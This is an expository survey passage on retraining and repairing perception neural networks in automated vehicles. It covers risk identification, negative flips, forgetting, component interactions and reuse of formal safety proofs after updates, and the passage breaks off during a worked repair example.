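# Updating a neural network for vehicle perception after a safety risk has been found

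## Perception networks, identified risks and the ways to change a network

An automated vehicle must identify what is around it before it can steer or brake, and deep neural networks do much of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters called weights, often millions of them. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples. A perception network takes data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and outputs a list of detected objects, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a position.

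Engineers do not write the rules a perception network uses to distinguish a person from a traffic cone, so they cannot fix a dangerous error by correcting a faulty line of code. They have to replace the released version with one that has different weights, which is called an update. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, an update that removes one error can introduce others on inputs that the old version got right.

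### From camera image to brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It is small enough to follow from end to end and exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar picks up an object ahead, the software calculates how soon the car would hit it if both kept their current speed and direction. If the time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights. The detector marks possible pedestrians and gives each a confidence score, and anything above 0.448 counts as a pedestrian. One further check compares the image with the training data, and another applies rules of thumb, such as rejecting pedestrians that appear to be in the air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

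At its top speed of 70 km/h, the simulated car covers about 78 metres in four seconds and records forty images, at ten a second. Missing the pedestrian in one image delays the brake by a tenth of a second, or two metres, but missing her in twenty is much more serious. SMIRK's requirements limit both isolated and repeated misses. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of runs of five consecutive images it must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would break the second limit, because about 4% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses and only 1% may. Real misses probably cluster, since neighbouring images show the same person in the same light.

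SMIRK goes straight from detection to braking, whereas a self-driving vehicle has two stages in between. Tracking joins successive detections into one moving object with a speed and a history, and planning predicts where each object will go and chooses the vehicle's path. A wrong class can cause errors in these stages, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label, now based on lidar, switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", but was never "pedestrian". At each switch the software dropped the object's tracking history,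 so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, neither of which called for braking. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path. It then delayed braking for another second as a precaution against false alarms, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it struck her.

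Perception failure was not the only cause of the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The labelling error could also be made less dangerous without changing a network. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

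Many network errors never cause the driving system to fail. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) distinguish an error of the network from a failure of the driving system and stress that one need not lead to the other. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop for a different sign with the same meaning, so the car behaves correctly even though the output is wrong.

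### How a risk comes to light

Whether an error counts as a safety risk depends on the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the driving system). SMIRK's domain is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Uber's test vehicles in Tempe had a much wider domain. They could drive at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural routes, in most weather, by day or night. Failure at night was therefore a concern in Uber's domain but would not be in SMIRK's.

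Some risks can be found by analysis before anyone drives the car. In a study of automated lane centering, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, used two standard methods. In the first, a hazard and operability study, analysts list a system's functions (24 here) and ask what happens if each one comes too late, too strongly or not at all. The second, systems-theoretic process analysis, starts from control actions that would be unsafe in a given context. The two methods produced almost the same list of hazards, and NHTSA merged the lists into five hazards, such as the car drifting out of its lane because the system steers too little. But the study followed ISO 26262, the industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, and expressly excluded perception failures and poor lighting.

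That omission is most of the problem for a neural network, which can miss a person even when every chip and cable works perfectly. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes the approach that the industry developed for this class of hazard, now the standard ISO 21448. Its key idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a fault-free function behave dangerously. In the chain of events that Abrecht and colleagues take from the standard, a triggering condition, such as a stop sign unlike any in the training data, activates a weakness in the network. The weakness produces a wrong output, which may make the vehicle behave hazardously.

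Tests have shown the same thing in cars on sale. Engineers at AAA, the American motoring club, drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road, five times per condition (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). A Honda Accord in good working order avoided the dummy in every daytime run but in only two of five at night. When the dummy wore a road worker's high-visibility clothing at night, the Accord did not react in any run. A Chevrolet Malibu did better with the clothing, avoiding the dummy in three night runs instead of one. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that two of three cars did not slow in any trial with reflective strips on the dummy's limbs. The third, a Subaru, hit the dummy in only one trial of the whole study.

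Five runs per condition is a small sample, but five misses out of five at night, against five successes by day, are hard to attribute to chance. Neither set of tests shows which component failed, and IIHS says the reason is unclear. A manufacturer would have to trace the fault to the network before retraining made sense. The Malibu's result also shows that triggering conditions are specific to a system, so engineers cannot simply copy a list of them from one car to another.

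A runtime monitor can flag problems while the system is running. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy indicates an input unlike the training data. SMIRK runs the monitor only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so the monitor can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed.

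Incidents on the road can also reveal risks. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles in use, partly because the world changes after the training data are complete. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network trained before electric scooters appeared would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, although the riders move much faster than people on foot.

### Rating the risk

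Once engineers know of a hazard, they usually decide how much it matters using hazard analysis and risk assessment, a method from ISO 26262. They rate how badly the hazard could hurt someone (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure), and how well a driver or others could still prevent the harm (controllability). The three ratings together determine a level, which sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

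SMIRK's developers compared two opposite errors by severity and controllability. A missed pedestrian has very high severity, but controllability is also high because the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing, or "ghost braking", is somewhat less severe, but a driver can do almost nothing about it. This comparison assumes that someone is at the wheel, since the driver's ability to brake is the only factor mitigating a missed pedestrian. *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* ("AI repair techniques for the safety of automated driving"), a poster from Japan's National Institute of Informatics by 石川 (Ishikawa), Arcaini and 吉岡 (Yoshioka), applies similar reasoning to single misclassifications, and shows that confusing the same two classes can lead to different harms. If the network mistakes a pedestrian ahead for a motorcyclist, the car doesn't brake and there is a collision, which is risk level 5. If it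 mistakes a motorcyclist close behind for a pedestrian, the car brakes needlessly and there is a rear-end crash, which is level 3.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate five weaknesses of deep neural networks themselves, taken from Sämann and colleagues: poor generalisation to new situations, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to disturbances. They assess each using the hazard analysis above and its counterpart in vehicle security, which rates a threat by its impact and feasibility. Six of their nine threat ratings are as follows.

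| Weakness | What could happen | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An object unlike the training data makes the network fail | High | Data augmentation, detection of unfamiliar input |
| Generalisation | Incoming data drift away from the training data and detection fails | High | Uncertainty estimation, retraining |
| Efficiency | Outputs reach the planner late | Low | Accept and monitor |
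| Explainability | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Explanation tools, logging |
| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense in the scene leads to a wrong manoeuvre | Medium | Plausibility constraints |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network output an empty road | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

Pavlitska and colleagues name retraining only once, as part of the treatment for data drift. Augmentation and adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading images) also change the network's weights, so treating most of the high risks involves some kind of update. Yet they do not rate the risk of updating the network. They list "model update and training pipeline" among the assets worth protecting but leave it out of the analysis because, they say, the five weaknesses do not directly affect it. They also say that the ratings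 rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, so a "high" rating is a reason to investigate further rather than a measurement.

### Three ways to change the network

Developers can change the training data, change the training objective, or search for new values for a few selected weights. The first two require retraining the network, either from scratch or from its current weights (fine-tuning).

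Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over $N$ examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows with the mismatch between output and label. Every example has equal weight. Abrecht and colleagues point out that this fits badly with safety engineering, where risk is exposure times severity. The formula roughly accounts for exposure, because frequent situations contribute more examples, but it leaves out severity.

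Developers can change the data by collecting or generating images of the situation that caused the error, varying existing images (augmentation), or repeating dangerous cases and removing some harmless ones. They can also keep the images and change the objective by multiplying each penalty by a factor $s_i$ that reflects severity, so that missing a pedestrian in the vehicle's path adds a larger penalty than missing one far off to the side. Including an image three times can have the same effect as giving it a factor of three, but only new data can supply a situation that the old data lacked. Even if developers keep all the old examples, the network may not keep its old behaviour. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes updates that add new data to the old, and reports that the updated model misclassifies many inputs that the old model classified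 correctly.

Weight-level repair changes some of a network's weights directly instead of retraining it. *Arachne* (2019) first uses inputs that the network gets wrong to locate the weights most likely to be responsible. As *NeuRecover* (2022) explains, Arachne looks only at connections into the final layer and ranks them by how strongly each affects the error, because searching tens of thousands of weights at once would take too much computation. It then searches for better values with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best settings found so far. A candidate scores well if it corrects the failing inputs and preserves the right answer on a fixed number of inputs that the network already handled correctly. Ishikawa and colleagues report that repair adjusts a few dozen weights at most, in networks with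 millions. They prefer this method because adding data or tuning the training seldom reduces one specific error and sometimes increases others. However, even a few dozen weights affect many outputs, and the search protects existing behaviour only as far as the sample of correct inputs represents it.

### Repaired cases and breaks

Whichever way developers make the change, they can run both versions on the same test images and compare the answers one by one. An image that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right is a repaired case. The reverse is a break, or negative flip. Suppose that the old version gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and the new one 9,200:

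| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,700 | 300 (breaks) |
| **Old version wrong** | 500 (repaired cases) | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and 300 images that used to be safe no longer are. The average cannot show this. The same two accuracies would fit an update with no breaks at all, or one with 800. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) therefore measures breaks directly, as a share of all test inputs:

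$$\text{NFR} = \frac{B}{N}$$

NFR stands for negative flip rate, $N$ is the number of test images, and $B$ is the number of breaks. A break is an image $x_i$ for which $f_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ matches the correct label $y_i$ but $f_{\text{new}}(x_i)$ does not. In the example, the NFR is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

The formula assumes one answer per image. A detector in a car marks many objects at once, so testers first need a rule for when a detection counts as correct, such as how closely the marked box must fit the person. The count also doesn't distinguish between more and less serious errors. Mistaking 300 motorcyclists for pedestrians is less serious than the reverse. The timing of errors matters too. If 300 misses are scattered over 300 drives, they might never delay braking by more than a tenth of a second, but at ten images a second, 300 consecutive misses mean that the car fails to detect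 a pedestrian for half a minute.

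## Why correcting one error can cause others

A perception network can become less safe even if its weights stay the same, because roads change after its training data are complete. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, therefore include updating among the measures that keep a network safe. They consider learning inside the car possible but awkward, because the car has little computing power for validating the result and few correct labels to learn from. They propose that vehicles send new data to a data centre, where engineers train and validate a new version, and that the vehicles then receive it over the air or in a workshop.

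In 2024, Abrecht and colleagues, an overlapping group at Bosch, revised the earlier paper's list of concerns. They kept the concern that the world changes and added the training process, which the earlier paper had treated as a black box. They warn that adding data for underrepresented cases may affect performance on other cases, and that tests may not reveal every side effect, though they argue this without measuring it. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) give a reason from industrial practice. They report that developers find it hard to suppress regressions as they intend because data drive the update.

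### Weights that serve several classes

Training changes the weights in small steps. For an image $x'$ that the network gets wrong, one step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the penalty $\ell$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla_\theta \ell(x')$ lists how fast the penalty would rise with each weight. Now take a different image $x$ that the network already gets right. Its margin $m(x)$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is right as long as the margin is positive. The step changes that margin by approximately

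$$\Delta m(x) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta m(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(x')$$

The product is zero if the network's outputs for the two images depend on entirely different weights. This is rare because the network uses the same early layers to detect edges and shapes for every class. When the product is positive, correcting $x'$ reduces the margin of $x$, and the network misclassifies $x$ if that margin was already small.

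Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how far such damage spreads. They trained a first model on a small, clean data set. For the update they continued training on a larger set that included the first one but also contained deliberate errors, and they ran both versions on the same test data. They reported two scores. With $B$ for the number of breaks, $R_{\text{old}}$ for the inputs the old version got right and $W_{\text{new}}$ for those the new version gets wrong, the scores are

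$$\text{BTC} = 1 - \frac{B}{R_{\text{old}}} \qquad\qquad \text{BEC} = 1 - \frac{B}{W_{\text{new}}}$$

Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. The earlier example update, with its 300 breaks, has a BTC of 96.7% but a BEC of only 62.5%, so three in eight of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make.

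In a test on printed and handwritten characters, Srivastava and colleagues enlarged the training set from 4,960 images to 24,800 and swapped a quarter of the labels within two look-alike pairs, "i" with "l" and "o" with "0". Accuracy still rose from 64% to 77%, but the new version misread 11% of the characters that the old one had read correctly. The digit 0 and the lower-case l made up about a third of these new errors, as expected from the swapped labels. Another 13% were capital Zs, although no Z had a wrong label, and accuracy on capital Z fell from 79% to 21%. A capital and a lower-case Z have the same shape, so a small shift in the shared weights may have been enough to make the network read one as the other.

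New classes also reduce margins. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), breaks are most likely when developers add classes, and smaller margins mean that even confident correct answers can flip. If developers added a class for e-scooter riders, for instance, the network would have to distinguish it from both "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Both studies used standard research data sets instead of road scenes, so damage across classes has been measured in classifiers but is only a reasonable expectation for detectors in cars.

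### Forgetting when the training mix changes

As long as the training set includes images of pedestrians at dusk, training on them restores the margins they lose to other updates. If engineers fine-tune the network only on new images of tunnel entrances, no training steps restore those margins. Researchers call the resulting loss forgetting. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), a study of object detectors that learn new categories in stages, describes the earlier categories as more susceptible to forgetting and lists missed parts and incomplete boxes among the symptoms.

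The most detailed counts from driving data concern planners. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two trained planners on recordings of real traffic, using seven groups of scenarios in sequence. They tested each planner before and after the updates on 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the permitted road area and direction, and make a minimum amount of progress. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 scenarios and Diffusion Planner passed 48.

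| Method of updating | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Training small added layers (adapters), original weights fixed | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters, with stored examples from earlier groups (replay) | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Even with its original weights frozen, Diffusion Planner failed more than half of the scenarios it used to pass. Replay nearly eliminated these failures. The order of the groups also mattered. With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner's driving score averaged about 0.79 after the first six groups, then dropped to 0.32 after the seventh. With the groups in reverse order, its final score was 0.78, close to the original 0.82.

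Some of the loss was not strictly forgetting, because PlanTF on average already drove worse than the original on each group immediately after training on it. PlanTF is trained to imitate the recorded human drivers, which is not the same as driving well. With replay, its average distance from the recorded path fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, but it still lost nine scenarios while gaining five.

These planners receive lists of objects, so the counts don't measure how often perception networks forget. Training on one group at a time is also a harsher test of forgetting than adding new images to the old ones. Li, Mao and colleagues recovered much of the loss when they trained on all seven groups together.

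A low forgetting score can hide new errors, just as average accuracy can. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) defines forgetting as the rate of old cases that the update gets newly wrong minus the rate that it gets newly right, so the two can cancel out.

### Chance in training

Breaks occur even when the data stay the same. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs produce different networks. Srivastava and colleagues isolated this effect with a very simple model that rates credit risk. They trained pairs of models on the same 6,000 examples, changed only the random seed, and repeated the comparison 25 times. Average accuracy was 70.5% for both models in a pair, but BTC was 94.5% and BEC 78.3%. The second model thus failed on about one in eighteen of the cases that the first got right. (The two scores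 do not quite fit together. At this accuracy, the first implies breaks in about 4% of all test cases and the second in about 6%.)

The models had little confidence in most of the cases that broke, but high confidence in a few. Over many pairs, about 800 of the 1,973 test cases broke at least once, so a case that survives one retraining may well break in the next. Deep networks should vary more than this simple model, because their training can end in many different solutions. Developers cannot expect to remove the effect entirely. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found it infeasible to eliminate all breaks even between successive passes through the data in a single training run.

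*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) provides an indirect measurement of this effect for detectors on driving images. It studies vehicles that run several detectors side by side, and reports how often the detectors' errors coincide on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two small detectors from the same family, at least one was right in 85.5% of object cases and both were right in 76.8%, so exactly one was right in 8.7%. Since YOLOv8n alone scored 80.6%, replacing it with YOLOv11n would introduce errors in roughly 4% of cases and correct them in roughly 5%. For RT-DETR and SSD, whose designs differ much more, exactly one was right in 23.5% of cases. These figures reflect both chance and differences in design, so they are a better guide to switching detectors than to retraining the same one.

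### Scores that cross a fixed threshold

Suppose a detector's cut-off for confidence scores is 0.5 and an update lowers one pedestrian's score from 0.55 to 0.47. The score has changed only slightly, but the detector no longer reports the pedestrian to the rest of the vehicle. Detectors usually compute such scores from a raw value $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and here $z$ has fallen by 0.32. A fall of this size puts at risk only the pedestrians that the old version barely detected. It would take a clearly visible pedestrian from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the cut-off.

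A cut-off is therefore specific to one version of a network. SMIRK's cut-off of 0.448 would have kept the detection of this pedestrian. Engineers can choose a new cut-off after an update, but lowering it also lets through more false detections, which cause more unnecessary braking.

The scores are not reliable probabilities either. Willers and colleagues say that networks tend to be overconfident and can produce very high scores for inputs far from their training data. They suggest that well-calibrated scores could help a vehicle combine several sensors. An update could then also cause harm if the new camera network gives generally higher scores, because the vehicle may give the camera more weight than a radar that is correct. In the credit-risk experiment, breaks clustered at low confidence, which fits this mechanism, but for pedestrians and fixed cut-offs the mechanism remains an argument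 rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Components tuned to the old version's errors

An update can cause a new error by removing one that another component had been correcting. For example, an old network might always place pedestrians two metres too close. The car brakes too early, so engineers make the planner add two metres to every distance. When a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the network reports 28, the planner uses 30, and the car stops 1.5 metres short of her. An update then corrects the network. It now reports 30 metres, the planner uses 32, and the car stops half a metre past where she was standing. The new network is more accurate in every test of the network alone, and the planner's code has not changed.

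This example is invented, but the practice behind it is real. Uber's one-second braking delay compensated for false alarms. If an update had removed the false alarms, the delay would still have slowed braking but would no longer have had any benefit. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar case in a fraud filter that looks for misspelt company names on receipts. They calculated that their more accurate character reader would raise the error rate on the fake name "Nlke" from 55% to 86%.

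Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured this effect on real road images. In their system, one network compares images from two cameras to estimate disparity, the sideways shift of each point between them. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes sixteen times as much distance error at 40 metres as at 10. Two other networks use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues changed the first network's training objective from errors in distance to errors in disparity. This reduced its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels. They then retrained the detectors on the new distances. Average precision, a score out of 100 that combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians. With a second type of detector, the score fell by about one point for cars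 and stayed about the same for pedestrians.

The two losses probably had different causes. Most cars in the data were far away, where the new network was less accurate. The pedestrians in the test were all within 20 metres, where it was more accurate, so the pedestrian detector should have improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier images of distant pedestrians had interfered with its training. When they trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new network's distances raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. Retraining everything downstream therefore does not always prevent a loss, but it helps to know which distances each component needs.

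The damage can be much greater if the parts that use the perception network's output are not retrained. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two perception networks that differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate (0.586 and 0.593 on the same measure). They then connected the second network to a driving policy trained with the first. In simulated right turns into dense traffic, the driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100, and the car completed only 54% of the route on average. Changing the sensor layout lowered the score to 15.3. Retraining the policy raised the score above 97 in both cases, and adding a small translating layer between the network and the policy did almost as well.

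This is close to a worst case for a perception update, because the network passes the policy numbers whose meaning arises only during training, and the second network's numbers meant something different. In a vehicle that passes on a list of objects instead, "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" means the same thing in every version, so a mismatch can come only from changes in errors, scores or timing.

Willers and colleagues note that a tracker can keep following an object that the network misses in a single image. But if engineers have set the tracker to keep an object through only two missed images, it can drop a pedestrian whom a new network misses in four images in a row, even if that network misses fewer pedestrians overall.

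A runtime monitor can cancel out a repair to the detector. If engineers retrained SMIRK's detector on an unfamiliar kind of scene but kept the old monitor, the detector could find a pedestrian in such a scene and the monitor could still reject the detection as unfamiliar. This effect is inferred from how the components work rather than from test results.

### Precision and timing on the vehicle's computer

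Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, while a vehicle's computer may run it with 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. The conversion, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of 256 values. This changes every score slightly, so decisions with small margins can change even without retraining.

The available measurement comes from text classifiers. *Alteron* (2026) compared four successive versions of a model, including a retrained, a compressed and a quantized one, on inputs whose answers should have stayed the same. It flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Only one of the 16 came from quantization, which suggests that quantization does less damage than retraining, but a small pilot on text is weak evidence about detecting a faint pedestrian in a camera image.

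An update can change a network's timing even if every output stays the same. A system that takes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds to process each one. If a larger new network needs 120, the software must skip images or fall further behind. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a late prediction can have the same consequences as a false one, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues rate late outputs as a low risk. Both positions are judgements, and which is right for a given car depends on how much spare time the old version left.

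## Formal analysis: when an old safety proof survives an update

Comparing two versions of a network on test images reveals only the new errors on those images. A formal proof covers every input in a defined set, including images that nobody has recorded. But the proof applies only to particular weights, so it lapses when an update changes them, and proving the same property again from scratch can take a very large amount of computation.

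Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, ask how much of the old proof developers can keep. Cheng was then at DENSO, a supplier of car parts. The starting point is a network $f$ with a proof that every input in a set $D_{in}$ leads to an output in a safe set $D_{out}$. Two things then happen. Engineers fine-tune the network, which turns $f$ into $f'$, and the vehicle meets inputs outside $D_{in}$, which adds a set $\Delta_{in}$. The question is whether the following still holds:

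$$\forall x \in D_{in} \cup \Delta_{in}:\; f'(x) \in D_{out}$$

### Reusing the bounds of each layer

A network computes its output in layers of neurons, and each neuron uses numbers from the layer before to produce a new one. Verification tools often go through the layers in order. For each layer $i$, they calculate a set $S_i$, usually a range for every neuron, that contains all the values the layer can produce from inputs in $D_{in}$. If the last set lies inside $D_{out}$, the network is safe on $D_{in}$. The tools make these sets larger than necessary because rough ranges are quick to calculate, and this slack makes it possible to reuse the proof after an update.

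Suppose first that only the input set has grown. If the first two layers still send every input into the old $S_2$, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. Cheng and Yan's example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between −1 and 1, and four neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -2x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\, 2h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3)$$

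If we treat each value separately, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each reach 3 and $h_3$ can be 0, so the rough upper bound on $h_4$ is 6 + 6 − 0 = 12. New data then raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1. This lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ reach 3.1 and raises the rough bound to 12.4, which is outside the range that the old proof used. But $h_1$ reaches 3.1 only when $x_1$ is 1.1 and $x_2$ is −1, where $h_2$ is 0. An exact calculation, which takes such conflicts into account, gives a maximum of 6.2 for $h_4$. This is well below 12, so the old proof holds for the larger input set. Exact calculations take a lot of computation, but this one involves only two layers.

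When the weights have changed, every layer needs a check. The new version of layer $i+1$ must send everything in $S_i$ into $S_{i+1}$, and the new last layer must send everything in $S_{n-1}$ into $D_{out}$, where $n$ is the number of layers. These checks are independent, so they can run on separate computers. Engineers can also check several layers together. In a six-layer network, three two-layer checks are harder to compute than six single-layer checks, but they depend on fewer of the old bounds.

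If one layer fails its check, engineers can widen its set and follow the wider set through the later layers until it fits inside an old one again. If it never fits, they have to verify the whole network from scratch. A failed check means only that the old proof does not cover the new network, not that the network is unsafe.

### Lipschitz constants and simplified networks

A Lipschitz constant $\ell$ limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes:

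$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le \ell\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

If every new input lies within a distance $\kappa$ of some old one, the output can move at most $\ell\kappa$ beyond its old range, where $\ell$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. In Cheng and Yan's example, the old inputs fill a square from 1 to 2 in both directions, the outputs lie in [1, 8], and any output in [−10, 10] is safe. New data widen the square by 0.01 on each side. The farthest new points are the corners, about 0.014 from the old square, which the example rounds up to 0.02. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the output can move at most 2 beyond its old range, so it stays within [−1, 10] and the network is still safe.

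The upper end now touches the limit of the safe range. An input slightly more than 0.02 away from the old square would make the argument fail, even if the network handled that input correctly. The method also works only if the weights are unchanged, because the constant describes the old network.

Simplified networks can help when the weights do change. Some proofs replace $f$ with a smaller network $\hat f$ whose possible outputs include all those of $f$, and then show that $\hat f$ is safe. If the possible outputs of $\hat f$ also include all those of the updated network $f'$, the proof also applies to $f'$. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a related method that splits the proof into two parts. The tool looks for a pattern of active neurons in a middle layer that guarantees the desired output. The other part is to prove that the inputs produce this pattern. If an update changes only the layers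 before the middle layer, the pattern still guarantees the output, and only the second part has to be proved again.

### The test on a small car

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of layer bounds on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. The car's network turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into one number, the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in a row, and the safety property held in every version. The table gives the time for each check as a share of the original proof time.

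| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enlarged input set** | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| **Changed weights** | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

The 37.52% figure is an exception because the original proof in that case was already quick. The figures for changed weights include only the time taken by the slowest of the parallel checks, so they measure waiting time rather than total computation.

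The savings are large, but the proofs cover only part of the network. Verification tools could not handle the convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters and turn it into numbers called features, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after them. Their $D_{in}$ is a set of ranges for the features, recorded on the whole data set and widened by a buffer. The proof guarantees that the steering point is safe as long as the features stay in these ranges, but it doesn't show which images produce such features. If the convolutional layers failed to detect an obstacle, every feature could still be within its usual range.

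They also kept the convolutional weights fixed during fine-tuning. Changing those weights could have changed what each feature represented, so they would have had to record the ranges again. Retraining from new random weights would probably make the old bounds useless for the same reason.

Even a complete proof rules out only breaks whose outputs fall outside the safe set $D_{out}$. If $D_{out}$ requires the correct class to have the highest score, the new version classifies every input in $D_{in}$ correctly, so no breaks can occur there. If $D_{out}$ only requires the steering point to stay within a certain range, the new version can still steer worse than the old one within that range.

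### Repair with a guarantee

If the old network violates the property, there is no safety proof to keep, and developers need an update that makes the network satisfy the property. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls this the provable repair problem. Search-based methods such as Arachne check their result only on sample inputs, whereas a provable repair must be guaranteed to satisfy its specification. The specification can be a list of inputs with their required outputs, or a region of infinitely many inputs. For example, the region could be all images on the straight line between a clear photograph and a foggy copy of it, which covers every amount of fog in between.

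Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, combine ordinary retraining with a proof at the end. Their tool first searches the region for inputs on which the network violates the property as badly as possible. It then resumes training with a penalty for each of these counterexamples:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\big(0,\, -c_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, and $c_i$ is negative when the network with weights $\theta$ violates the property on counterexample $i$. The factor $\mu_i$ doubles after every round in which the violation remains. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier tries to prove the property for the whole region. If it finds another violation, training starts again.

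Most work on provable repair uses ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which describe distance, angles and speeds. One property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the least recommended advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 cases within three hours each. It also repaired all 100 cases on a network that reads handwritten digits and 88 of 100 on one that classifies colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. In each image case, the guarantee covered one picture and all versions of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

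nRepair, an earlier method, succeeded in 29 of the aircraft cases, one more than SpecRepair. But its repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on only 87.6% of sampled inputs (the median), compared with 99.5% for SpecRepair. Both sets of networks provably satisfy the property, and the proof says nothing about this difference.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the new weights directly. One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. For negative inputs, the network computes

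$$y = 0.5\,\max(0,\, wx) + c$$

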